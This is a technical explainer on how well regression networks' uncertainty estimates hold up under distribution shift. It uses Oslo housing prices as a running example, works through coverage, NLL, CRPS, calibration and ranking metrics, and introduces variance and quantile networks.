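# How well regression networks' uncertainty estimates hold up when the inputs shift

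## Regression uncertainty and the ways inputs can shift

Regression predicts a number from a set of inputs, such as the price of a flat from its size and address, or the concentration of a gas from a sensor's response. Training a neural network for regression fits its many weights to examples with known answers. A plain network returns one number per input, with no indication of how far off that number may be. Other designs return a predictive distribution, which is a probability distribution over the values the target could take for that input, or a prediction interval, a range that should contain the target with a stated probability such as 90%. Engineers, doctors and lenders can use this reported uncertainty to decide which predictions to act on. But the uncertainty comes from the same training data as the prediction, so it may no longer be accurate when the inputs change.

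### Intervals, coverage and two sources of uncertainty

Flat prices in Oslo will serve as a running example. *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction* (Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues, 2023) describes 26,362 sales from 2016 and 2017, each with a price and 17 features such as size, floor, age, coordinates and month of sale. The paper is mostly about tree-based valuation models, but a network could learn from the same data. Suppose a network predicts a Gaussian distribution for one flat's price, with a mean of 4.0 million kroner and a standard deviation of 0.4 million. A Gaussian has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so the 90% interval runs from about 3.34 to 4.66 million.

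A single sale cannot show whether that interval was right. Many sales can. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, define the coverage of a set of intervals $C(x_i)$ on $N$ test examples as the share that contain their targets $y_i$:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{y_i \in C(x_i)\}$$

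The model is calibrated if this share equals the stated level. If its 90% intervals contain only 700 of 1,000 sale prices, it is overconfident. But a calibrated model can still be uninformative. Giving every flat the same interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of all Oslo prices, would reach 90% coverage without using any information about individual flats. Coverage is also an average, so it can be 90% overall even if the intervals are too wide in some parts of Oslo and too narrow in others. Hjort and colleagues warn that a standard way of setting interval widths causes these errors.

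Two flats with identical entries in the table can still sell for different prices. The table has no column for the floor plan or the quality of the interior, and bidding in the auction adds more variation. This variation is aleatoric uncertainty, and more sales of the same sort would not reduce it. It may be constant or depend on the input, as when expensive flats have less predictable prices than cheap ones. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the function, which more data would reduce. The median flat in the Oslo table measures 62 m², and more than 90% measure 100 m² or less. Many different curves therefore fit the small flats about equally well but predict different prices for a flat of 300 m².

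Kendall and Gal (2017) explain in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* that epistemic uncertainty, unlike aleatoric uncertainty alone, can identify inputs that differ from the training data. A network that has learned only how noisy prices are at each size won't necessarily report a wider spread at a size absent from its training set.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between the two a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the model class and the features. If valuers added a column for interior quality to the Oslo table, a network could learn part of what had been noise.

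### What can change between training and use

The joint distribution of inputs $x$ and targets $y$ factors as $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. In the Oslo case, $p(x)$ describes which flats come up for valuation, and $p(y \mid x)$ describes what a flat with given entries sells for. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on classifiers, calls any change in the joint distribution "dataset shift". Covariate shift is the special case in which $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ does not. The reliability of the reported uncertainty depends both on whether $p(y \mid x)$ has stayed the same and on whether the training set contains anything like the new inputs.

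Covariate shift with overlap is the mildest case. Suppose flats above 100 m² make up 8% of the training sales and 60% of the flats that a bank now wants to value. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an input is under the test distribution than under the training distribution, is then 7.5 for the large flats and about 0.43 for the rest. The relationship between inputs and prices is unchanged, and the training set contains some large flats, but coverage can still fall. If the 90% intervals contain 91% of the prices of small flats and 78% of the prices of large ones, overall coverage is 90% on the training mix and 83% on the bank's mix, even though the intervals are the same. The bank can correct for this because the held-out sales include large flats, whose errors it can measure and weight more heavily.

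A gap inside the training range is harder to notice. Sentrum, Oslo's central district, has no sales in the table because offices and tourist attractions take up most of it. Its longitude and latitude each lie within the range of the other sales, so checking one input at a time would not flag a flat there. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, created such gaps deliberately. They sorted a dataset by one input, held out the middle third as a test set, trained on the outer two thirds, and repeated this for every input. Gustafsson and colleagues put the gap in the target instead. They trained networks to count cells in microscope images containing 1 to 50 or 150 to 200 cells, then tested them on images containing 1 to 200. In both designs the underlying relation stays the same, but the training data can inform predictions in the gap only through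 an assumption about how smoothly the function varies between the gap's edges. A model's uncertainty should be higher in the middle of the gap than at its edges.

In extrapolation, the test inputs lie beyond the range of the training data. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, train on concrete specimens up to 28 days old and predict the strength of older ones. They also train on the coolest 75% of a power plant's operating hours and predict its output in the hottest quarter. The Oslo equivalent is a 500 m² penthouse when the largest flat in the table is 343 m². The chemistry of concrete does not change after day 28, so in principle the old function still applies. But the likelihood ratio is no longer finite, and there are no held-out examples to show how large the errors are beyond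 the training range. Lawal and colleagues conclude that no method calibrated on the training population can guarantee coverage in this case. The model's uncertainty estimate there depends on how the model is built. A network of rectified linear units, which are very common, extrapolates in straight lines, and its variance output has not been trained in that region either.

Input corruption changes the recorded description of a flat, but not the flat itself. If a clerk enters 62 m² as 26, the network will predict the price of a very small flat. The relation between price and true size is unchanged, but the relation between price and recorded size is different, because some flats recorded at 26 m² are actually much larger. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) treat corruptions as covariate shift because a distorted picture keeps its true label. That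 is reasonable for mild blur but fits the mistyped size poorly. The corrupted entry carries less information than a clean one, so an interval that reflects the added uncertainty would have to be wider than those the network learned from clean data.

A corrupted input is easier to detect when its value falls outside the normal range. One air-quality dataset codes missing readings as −200, a value none of its working sensors would return. Lawal and colleagues dropped the affected hours, which left 7,344 of 9,357. In the Oslo table, a missing entry for balcony or elevator becomes 0, which is also the code for having none. If a registry stopped recording elevators, every new flat would therefore be coded the same way as a flat without one.

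In the remaining kind of shift, the relation between input and target changes, so the old function no longer holds. This can happen even when the inputs look ordinary, as in the same air-quality dataset. A low-cost device with five metal-oxide sensor channels stood next to a certified analyser on a city road in Italy from March 2004 to April 2005. The task is to predict the analyser's carbon monoxide reading from the device's sensor responses, the temperature and the humidity. Lawal and colleagues train on the hours before 1 December 2004 and test on the hours after. For each input variable, at most 1.6% of the later points fall outside the earlier range, but winter conditions and sensor ageing change how the sensor response maps to carbon monoxide. The training set contains many similar inputs paired with targets that no longer apply, so even a model that estimates epistemic uncertainty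 very well could justifiably assign low epistemic uncertainty to its predictions. Detecting the change requires new target measurements because the inputs alone cannot reveal it.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) attributes the prevalence of changed relations between inputs and target in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders. In image tasks, by contrast, human labels stay consistent across datasets. A missing variable could clearly cause such a change in the Oslo table. If sellers began renovating before a sale, flats with the same 17 entries would sell for more than before.

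How a shift is classified can depend on which columns the inputs include. The month of sale in the Oslo table runs from 1 to 24, so a sale in January 2018 is in month 25, outside the training range. Without that column, the same sale has unremarkable inputs, but the relation between inputs and target may have drifted. Lawal and colleagues face the same ambiguity in the air-quality task, where calendar time is not an input.

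### Why a random split cannot detect any of this

The usual way to test a regression model is to shuffle the data, train on one part and score the model on the rest. If the Oslo sales are split this way, the test flats come from the same districts, the same 24 months and nearly the same mix of sizes as the training flats. Neither part contains a sale in Sentrum or a flat of 500 m², so two networks that agree wherever the table has sales would get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere. Lawal and colleagues explain this in terms of exchangeability: after a random split, the order of training and test points carries no information, and calibration is easiest under that condition. The overlap case is a partial exception, because breaking down the test errors by size would show that predictions are worse for large flats, although the single overall score would not.

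Foong and colleagues saw the difference on small public datasets. Mean-field variational inference, an approximate Bayesian method, was one of the two best methods on random splits. But on the gap splits of two datasets, one on the energy needs of buildings and one on ship turbines, it did about as badly as a network that ignored weight uncertainty, and both failed catastrophically.

### From classification to regression

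Ovadia and colleagues describe their comparison of uncertainty under shift as the first large one. It covered only classification, using images, newsgroup posts and clicks on advertisements. They applied 16 types of distortion at five strengths to two standard image collections. Ideally, a classifier's confidence would fall to match its accuracy, but the uncertainty estimates of every method they tried got worse as the shift grew.

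Good calibration on ordinary test data usually did not carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling, which rescales a classifier's confidence to fit a validation set, worked well on unshifted and slightly distorted data but fell behind other methods as the shift grew. On the advertising data, it did worse under shift than no recalibration. Deep ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, performed best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit, but their calibration also degraded under shift. On handwritten digits, however, a variational Bayesian network had the best probability scores under strong shift, despite having the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set. The same method was hard to get working on larger datasets.

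Systematic work on regression came later. The gap splits of Foong and colleagues date from the same month as the classification study but used small tables and few methods. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (2021) proposed metrics for regression under shift and tried them on weather data. In 2023, Gustafsson and colleagues still found the problem "not well-studied for regression" and assembled a benchmark of eight image datasets. Lawal and colleagues made a similar complaint in October 2026 about comparisons that rely on random splits, though by then it was truer of engineering tables than of regression as a whole. Reliability also remained a problem. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) starts from the observation that networks often fail to give reliable uncertainty estimates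 under covariate shift.

Results on classifiers do not automatically transfer to regression, because a numerical target has no fixed list of possible values. A classifier with ten classes can express complete ignorance by giving each a probability of one tenth, and its worst error is choosing the wrong class. A network that predicts prices by extending a straight line from 100 m² to 500 m² can miss by any amount. It also cannot express complete ignorance with a uniform distribution, because none exists over all numbers, so someone has to choose how wide an interval, in kroner, counts as "very uncertain". One conformal method in the comparison by Lawal and colleagues can return an infinitely wide interval, which amounts to giving no answer.

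Regression models that output a full distribution also need an assumption about the shape of the noise. Ten class probabilities can represent any distribution over ten classes, but a mean and a variance define a distribution only if its shape is assumed. Kendall and Gal assume a Gaussian, as is common. Oslo prices give some reason to doubt that assumption. They average 4.28 million kroner with a standard deviation of 1.84 million, and the lowest price is about two standard deviations below the mean while the highest is almost thirteen above it. Those figures describe all flats together, and prices of similar flats may well be more symmetric. But if they too have a long upper tail, a symmetric interval will miss unexpectedly high prices more often than unexpectedly low ones. A valuer can check this where there are past sales, but there are none for the flats in Sentrum.

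## What RMSE, likelihood and coverage tell apart

The most common score for a regression model is the root-mean-square error. For $N$ test inputs with targets $y_i$ and predicted means $\mu_i$, it is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\mu_i)^2}$$

and its square is the mean squared error, or MSE. The stated variance does not appear in the formula, so multiplying all of a network's intervals by ten would leave its RMSE unchanged. If RMSE rises after a shift, the predictions have got worse, but the stated uncertainty may or may not have grown with the errors.

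The negative log-likelihood takes the stated variance into account. If the network predicts a Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each input, then

$$\text{NLL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma_i^2) + \frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right]$$

A small variance magnifies the squared error and a large one increases the logarithmic term, so a network cannot get a low NLL just by predicting very narrow or very wide distributions. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) classes the NLL as a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when the predicted distribution equals the true one. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) show in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* that the expected NLL equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the predicted distribution,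 a measure of how far apart they are, plus a constant that is the same for every model.

### Separating accuracy from spread

Suppose the network states the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every input. The NLL is then $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \text{MSE}/(2\sigma^2)$. Let $r = \text{MSE}/\sigma^2$ be the actual mean squared error divided by the stated variance. Substituting $\sigma^2 = \text{MSE}/r$, then adding and subtracting one half, gives

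$$\text{NLL} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e\cdot\text{MSE})}_{\text{accuracy term}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(r-1-\log r)}_{\text{spread penalty}}$$

The accuracy term depends only on RMSE and is the lowest NLL that any constant variance can reach at that RMSE. The spread penalty is zero when $r=1$ and positive otherwise. It is asymmetric, since a standard deviation three times too small adds 2.90 to the NLL and one three times too large adds only 0.65.

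The unit here is 0.4 million kroner, the standard deviation given for the Oslo flat. On ordinary test data the network has an RMSE of 1 and predicts $\sigma=1$, so its NLL is 1.42 and, if the errors are Gaussian, its 90% intervals contain 90% of prices. A shift then raises RMSE to 3. If $\sigma$ stays at 1, $r$ is 9 and the NLL is 2.52 + 2.90 = 5.42, where 2.90 is the spread penalty. The interval still extends 1.645 units either side of the prediction, but that is now only 0.55 standard deviations of the errors, so it contains about 42% of prices. If $\sigma$ rises to 3 instead, RMSE is still 3, but the spread penalty is zero, the NLL is 2.52 and coverage is 90%.

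| Outcome | RMSE | Stated σ | NLL | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE steady, spread right | 1 | 1 | 1.42 | 90% |
| RMSE steady, spread too narrow | 1 | 1/3 | 4.32 | 42% |
| RMSE steady, spread too wide | 1 | 3 | 2.07 | over 99.9% |
| RMSE up, spread right | 3 | 3 | 2.52 | 90% |
| RMSE up, spread too narrow | 3 | 1 | 5.42 | 42% |

If RMSE and NLL are both unchanged, the shift has not degraded average accuracy or average spread. But RMSE can also stay the same while the intervals become too narrow or too wide, for instance because the variance output drifts on unfamiliar inputs. Someone monitoring only RMSE would miss this, whereas NLL would rise and coverage would show in which direction the intervals were wrong.

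When RMSE rises but coverage stays at 90%, the network has become less useful without becoming overconfident. *Approaching Neural Network Uncertainty Realism* (2021) likewise notes that even poor predictions can have perfectly realistic uncertainties. The worst outcome for a bank is a higher RMSE with an unchanged $\sigma$, because the valuations are then three times less accurate and the intervals don't show it.

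These outcomes can have the same NLL. A value of 2.52 could come from the calibrated network with an RMSE of 3, or from a network whose RMSE is still 1 but whose stated $\sigma$ has shrunk to 0.46, which reduces coverage to 55%. Models can also rank differently by NLL than by RMSE. Deshpande and colleagues give examples of this even in simple linear models. In the table, the calibrated network with an RMSE of 3 has a lower NLL than the overconfident network with an RMSE of 1.

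### When the stated variance differs between inputs

Most networks that output a variance give each input its own. The split then applies input by input. Write $m(x)$ for the expected squared error at input $x$, and $r(x) = m(x)/\sigma^2(x)$. Averaging over the test inputs gives an expected NLL of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e\cdot\text{MSE}) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\text{MSE} - \mathbb{E}\log m(x)\big] \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}\big[r(x)-1-\log r(x)\big]$$

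The new term, in brackets after the minus sign, measures how much a model can gain by distinguishing easy inputs from hard ones. It is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

Suppose half the flats are small, with an RMSE of 1, and half are large, with an RMSE of 3. The overall MSE is 5. Predicting a variance of 5 for every flat gives an NLL of 2.22, while predicting 1 for the small flats and 9 for the large ones gives 1.97. If the network swaps the two values, the NLL rises to 3.75 and coverage is 71%, but the average predicted variance still equals the MSE, so comparing those averages would not reveal the mistake. On real data $m(x)$ is unknown because each input usually occurs only once, so any check against it has to pool similar inputs.

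### Where a low NLL can mislead

Better accuracy alone can produce most of an improvement in NLL. In *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) evaluated nine random forests (a tree-based method) trained on between 100 and 150,000 molecules to predict a chemical property. RMSE fell from 1.29 to 0.75 and NLL from 1.73 to 1.11. By the constant-variance formula, the fall in RMSE accounts for 0.54 of the 0.62 drop in NLL. They warn that the more accurate of two models can have the lower NLL even if its uncertainties are completely random.

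Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, find the same ambiguity in the original evidence for MC dropout, which estimates uncertainty from the spread of repeated predictions made with random units switched off. MC dropout matched or beat two rivals on likelihood on all ten standard datasets, but it also had the lower RMSE on nine of them. Combining one model's means with another's variances is one way to find out whether the means or the variances produced the better likelihood.

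A few badly missed points can also dominate the NLL, because the penalty grows with the square of the error. Suppose 1,000 calibrated predictions with $\sigma=1$ have an NLL of 1.42, and we add one penthouse that the network valued at 4 million kroner and that sold for 24 million, an error of 50 units. That sale raises the NLL to about 2.67, a bigger increase than tripling every error and every stated spread would cause. Coverage falls by a tenth of a percentage point. *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (2025) notes that the NLL can overemphasise the tails. Whether that is a fault depends on the use, since a lender may care a great deal about one error of 20 million. Capping the penalty creates another problem. A forecasting challenge for influenza truncated its log score at −10, and *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) points out that the truncated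 score is no longer proper.

The NLL also depends on the target's units. If the target were measured in kroner instead of units of 0.4 million kroner, every NLL in the table would be 12.9 higher. Differences between models on the same data would not change, but readers can learn little about calibration from a single NLL and cannot compare NLLs across datasets.

NLL also depends on the assumed noise shape. In *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024) generated targets that fell on one of two curves with equal probability. An ensemble with a Gaussian output predicted the midpoint with a wide spread and had an NLL of 0.81, while the true distribution had −0.79. An energy-based network, which can represent two peaks, reached −0.65. The ensemble had a higher NLL because its output had only one peak, and no choice of variance would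 have fixed that.

Finally, a good NLL does not show that a model has correctly separated aleatoric uncertainty (noise) from epistemic uncertainty (ignorance). Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line to 100 points, using a model that assumed too little noise. The exact Bayesian calculation gave a 95% interval for the slope of 0.63 to 1.07. When they increased the uncertainty about the line, the test likelihood improved, because the extra epistemic uncertainty made up for the missing aleatoric uncertainty. The version with the best likelihood gave an interval of −0.29 to 1.99. The total uncertainty was about right on data like the training set, but outside that range the two errors may not cancel.

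### Scores for whole distributions and intervals

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is less sensitive to extreme misses. It compares the predicted cumulative distribution $F$ with a step at the observed value:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{z\ge y\}\big)^2\,dz$$

For a Gaussian prediction, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is $\sigma\,[\,z(2\Phi(z)-1)+2\phi(z)-1/\sqrt{\pi}\,]$, where $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$ and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. Lower scores are better. The score has the same units as the target and equals the absolute error when the prediction has no spread.

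The mispriced penthouse would add only 0.05 to an average CRPS of 0.56. This mild penalty for large errors also makes CRPS less sensitive than NLL to overconfidence. After the shift to an RMSE of 3, the average CRPS is 1.96 if the network keeps $\sigma=1$ and 1.69 if $\sigma$ rises to 3, a difference of 16%. The NLL is more than twice as high in the first case as in the second. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes CRPS as sometimes "quite lenient towards extreme mispredictions".

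For a model that reports only an interval from $L$ to $U$ at level $1-\alpha$, the interval score is

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (U-L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(L-y)\,\mathbb{1}\{y<L\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-U)\,\mathbb{1}\{y>U\}$$

At the 90% level, $2/\alpha$ is 20. The interval for the Oslo flat was 1.32 million kroner wide, so a sale inside it scores 1.32, and a sale 0.1 million above its upper end scores 1.32 + 20 × 0.1 = 3.32. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) explains that CRPS pools performance over all quantiles of the distribution, while the interval score pools it over only two. Both scores are proper, but because they combine accuracy with spread, neither replaces a separate calibration check.

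### Scores for calibration, sharpness and ranking

One such check repeats the coverage calculation at every level. If $C(p)$ is the share of targets inside the intervals of level $p$, the miscalibration area is

$$A = \int_0^1 |C(p)-p|\,dp$$

In practice, researchers approximate the area between $C(p)$ and $p$ using a grid of levels. The area ranges from 0 to 0.5 and does not depend on the target's units. With Gaussian errors, it is about 0.30 whether the intervals are three times too narrow or three times too wide, so researchers also need the sign of $C(p)-p$ to distinguish the two cases.

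Sharpness is measured by the average predicted width, for example $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (U_i-L_i)$, with smaller widths being sharper. This width does not depend on the targets, so it means little alone. *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022) cites the usual principle of maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Under shift, the width also helps to explain the coverage. If coverage is unchanged and the intervals are three times wider, the model has adjusted to larger errors. If the width is unchanged too, the errors did not grow enough to require wider intervals.

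Comparing errors with variances gives more local information. The evaluator sorts the predictions by stated variance, divides them into $B$ bins, and compares the root mean variance (RMV) of each bin with its RMSE. In a calibrated model they agree in every bin. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) summarises the gaps as the expected normalised calibration error:

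$$\text{ENCE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\frac{|\text{RMV}_j-\text{RMSE}_j|}{\text{RMV}_j}$$

Rasmussen and colleagues constructed a case in which the comparison by bins reveals a mismatch that the overall miscalibration area does not show. They made the errors 25% too large where the stated uncertainty was low and 20% too small where it was high. Each half had a miscalibration area of 0.07, but over the whole set the deviations cancelled and the area was close to zero.

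Ranking scores ask whether the predictions with the highest uncertainty also have the largest errors. In sparsification, the evaluator removes the most uncertain predictions step by step and recomputes the mean absolute error (MAE) of the rest. Removing predictions in order of their actual errors gives the best possible curve, called the oracle. The area between the curves is

$$\text{AUSE} = \int_0^1 \frac{\text{MAE}_U(\alpha)-\text{MAE}_O(\alpha)}{\text{MAE}(0)}\,d\alpha$$

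where $U$ marks removal by stated uncertainty, $O$ removal by actual error and $\alpha$ the fraction removed. Even a perfect model doesn't reach zero, because a correct $\sigma$ describes the typical size of an error and not the error that occurred. On data with constant noise, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues found an AUSE of 0.59 for the true distribution itself.

Rank correlation between uncertainties and errors has the same limitation. When Rasmussen and colleagues drew errors from correct Gaussian distributions whose $\sigma$ ran from 0.5 to 1.5, the correlation was only 0.31. They recommend simulating the correlation that correct uncertainties would give and comparing the observed correlation with it.

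A ranking also carries no information about scale. Dividing every stated $\sigma$ by ten does not change the order of the predictions, so AUSE and the rank correlation stay the same. But if the original intervals were calibrated, coverage at the 90% level falls to 13%. That drop matters a lot to anyone who reads the intervals, though it need not matter if the aim is only to choose which cases to measure next. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering* notes that calibration is unnecessary for that use.

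### A good average with a failing subgroup

Coverage is an average over inputs, which *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) calls "marginal", so it can be close to the intended level overall while being too high for some inputs and too low for others. In the half-small, half-large set of flats, with a variance of 5 stated for every flat, the 90% intervals contain nearly 100% of the small flats' prices and 78% of the large flats', for an overall coverage of 89%. In a similar example from Sluijterman and colleagues, a constant $\sigma$ that is right only on average gives a 68% interval with 65% coverage.

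ENCE would not detect the problem in the Oslo example. It groups predictions by stated variance, which is the same for every flat, so all the flats fall into one group, and that group's RMSE exactly equals the stated standard deviation. Finding the failure requires splitting the test set by an input, such as size.

Sluijterman and colleagues also point out that errors caused by a wrong function are not independent. They consider a line through the origin, $y=ax$, with an interval that contains the true slope in 95% of repeated experiments. In any one experiment, the resulting band contains the true line at every $x$ or at none (apart from the origin), so its coverage on a single test set is 100% or 0% even though the procedure is perfectly calibrated.

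On ordinary data, noise in the targets usually weakens the correlation between a network's errors at different test points. In extrapolation, the error in the learned function can be much larger than the noise, so coverage from one trained network on one shifted test set may be closer to a single observation than to an average over thousands of independent ones. Repeating the comparison with new training sets would help, and so would using simulated data, for which the true function is known.

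### Scoring a model that may decline to answer

In selective prediction, a model answers only inputs whose uncertainty score is below a threshold and passes the rest to a person. Its interval coverage on the answered inputs should be reported with the answer rate, because a model can look excellent by answering only one easy input in a hundred.

In the previous section's bank example, the network's 90% intervals contained 91% of small flats' prices. If the threshold makes the network decline every large flat, it answers 92% of requests on the training mix and 40% on the bank's mix. Coverage on the answered flats is 91% on both mixes, so it doesn't show that the shift makes the network leave most requests to human valuers.

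A single score can include the refusals if declining has a price. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, charge the squared error for an answer and a fixed cost $\lambda$ for abstaining. If the stated uncertainty is correct, the best policy is to answer whenever $\sigma^2\le\lambda$. The average cost is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[(y_i-\mu_i)^2\,\mathbb{1}\{\sigma_i^2\le\lambda\}+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}\{\sigma_i^2>\lambda\}\Big]$$

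With an RMSE of 1 on small flats, 3 on large ones and $\lambda=4$, declining the large flats gives a loss of 1.24 per request on the training mix and 2.80 on the bank's, so the deterioration is now visible. Declining them is still worthwhile on the bank's mix, because answering every request would give a loss of 5.80.

The weakness of this score is that someone must choose $\lambda$. Schneider and colleagues show that familiar scores imply a choice. MSE corresponds to an infinite penalty for abstaining, so the model always answers. Under some restrictions, the NLL corresponds to averaging over many values of $\lambda$ with weights proportional to $1/\lambda^2$, which puts most of the weight on penalties near zero.

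### How far the metrics disagree

Wibbeke, Schönfisch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression*, tested whether the metrics rank datasets in the same order. They trained ensembles of five small networks on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets, each split 70/30 without a deliberate shift.

The metrics fell into two groups, each with similar rankings within it. The first contained RMSE, sharpness, NLL, CRPS and the interval score. The second contained metrics that compare stated with observed frequencies, including a version of the miscalibration area, and its rankings often differed from the first group's. On one dataset, the ensemble scored worst on the frequency metrics but well on the first group. Some disagreement is expected, because a dataset that is hard to predict has a high RMSE and CRPS even if the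 intervals are perfectly calibrated.

Wibbeke and colleagues applied four recalibration methods, which adjust a model's uncertainty estimates after training, to the real datasets. In nearly every combination of method and dataset, at least one metric improved by more than 3% and another got worse by more than 3%. A researcher could therefore present almost any of these adjustments as a success by choosing the metric after seeing the results.

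To find out which metrics to trust, Wibbeke and colleagues generated predictions with known, correct spreads and then distorted them. When they shrank every standard deviation by 10%, the frequency metrics reliably got worse, while the proper scores mostly moved by less than 3%. This is because the change adds only 0.012 to an NLL of 1.42, by the formula for the spread penalty, but lowers the coverage of a 95% interval to about 92%. A percentage threshold also favours metrics whose ideal value is zero, since any movement away from zero is a large percentage.

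When Wibbeke and colleagues multiplied the predicted means by 0.9, the proper scores other than NLL often improved, which they count against those scores. But some of the scaled predictions may have been more accurate. Each original prediction was the true value plus noise, and shrinking such a prediction by 10% reduces its expected squared error whenever the true value is within about 4.4 noise standard deviations of zero.

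The most reliable metrics in the hardest test, where both means and spreads were wrong by varying amounts, were ENCE, a similar score in squared units, and the coverage width-based criterion. This criterion multiplies the average interval width, as a share of the target's range, by a factor that depends on coverage:

$$1+\mathbb{1}\{\text{coverage}<1-\alpha\}\,e^{-50(\text{coverage}-(1-\alpha))}$$

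A coverage shortfall of three percentage points multiplies the score by about 5.5, and a fall from 90% to 42% multiplies it by more than ten billion. The criterion is therefore good for detecting small failures but nearly useless for measuring how bad a large one is. Wibbeke and colleagues recommend ENCE, which doesn't require choosing a penalty constant, and advise using at least 500 to 1,000 test points. Rasmussen and colleagues had also preferred comparing errors with variances.

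Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues instead recommended a frequency-based calibration error, which they found the most stable and the easiest to interpret. Their experiments under shift show why it isn't enough alone. In one, they removed the middle 30% of the input range from the training data and tested on the full range. The ensemble's NLL was 36.4, against −1.59 for the true distribution, because its stated spread in the gap was far too small. Its uncertainty ranking was still nearly as good as the true distribution's, with an AUSE of 0.60 against 0.55. The calibration error was clearly higher than the true distribution's, at 0.0145 against 0.0001, but it gives little idea of how large the misses were.

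In the other experiment, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues added increasing noise to pairs of stereo images from which a network estimated disparity, the offset between matching pixels that indicates depth. The average error rose from 1.0 to 5.5 pixels and the NLL more than doubled, but calibration error fell from 0.27 to 0.17 and AUSE from 0.16 to 0.10. They take the two falling scores as evidence that the network's training method captures uncertainty under noise. The network's distributions may also have been too wide to begin with, and the errors may have grown to fit them. They report a lack of sharpness as a side effect of the training method, which supports this explanation. A calibration score that improves under shift is therefore hard to interpret without the RMSE and the average width of the distributions.

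Even a well-chosen calibration metric may not predict which model is most useful. Schneider and colleagues tested this with a wind-farm operator who bids in an electricity market only when the forecast is certain enough. They ranked models by each metric and by actual payoff, then measured how well the rankings agreed on a scale from −1 to 1. The median agreement was −0.16 for NLL, 0.09 for MSE and −0.24 for calibration error. Two metrics they had designed around decisions agreed best with payoff, but reached only 0.16, and across repeated test samples the agreement for both ranged from below zero to about 0.4.

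## Single networks that learn a variance or quantiles

Giving a network extra outputs is the least computationally demanding way to get a predictive distribution from it. A mean-variance network outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ for each input, while a quantile network outputs the two ends of an interval directly. Either design needs only one trained network and one pass per prediction, so it takes little more computation than plain regression. But both learn their spread from errors on the training examples, and these errors give no information about inputs unlike those examples.

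### How the extra outputs learn a spread

A variance has to be positive, so the network usually outputs its logarithm, or passes a raw output $a$ through the softplus function $\log(1+e^a)$. Training then changes the weights in small steps that lower the Gaussian NLL. For one sale with price $y$, the gradients with respect to the two outputs are

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{NLL}}{\partial\mu} = \frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{NLL}}{\partial\sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2-(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}$$

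Each gradient descent step raises the predicted variance $\sigma^2$ if the squared error is larger than $\sigma^2$ and lowers it if the error is smaller. Over many similar flats, these steps cancel out when $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared error. The variance output is therefore a second regression whose targets are the squared residuals of the first.

This second regression is harder than the first because each flat supplies only one residual. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019) point out in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* that a single observation cannot determine a variance unless the mean is already known. The network therefore has to pool residuals from neighbouring inputs. Even when the mean is known, a single squared Gaussian residual is smaller than the true variance 68% of the time, so the learned variance is more likely to be too small than too large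 where data are sparse.

A quantile network uses the pinball loss instead. For an output $q$ that should be the quantile at level $\tau$, the loss is

$$\rho_\tau(y,q) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

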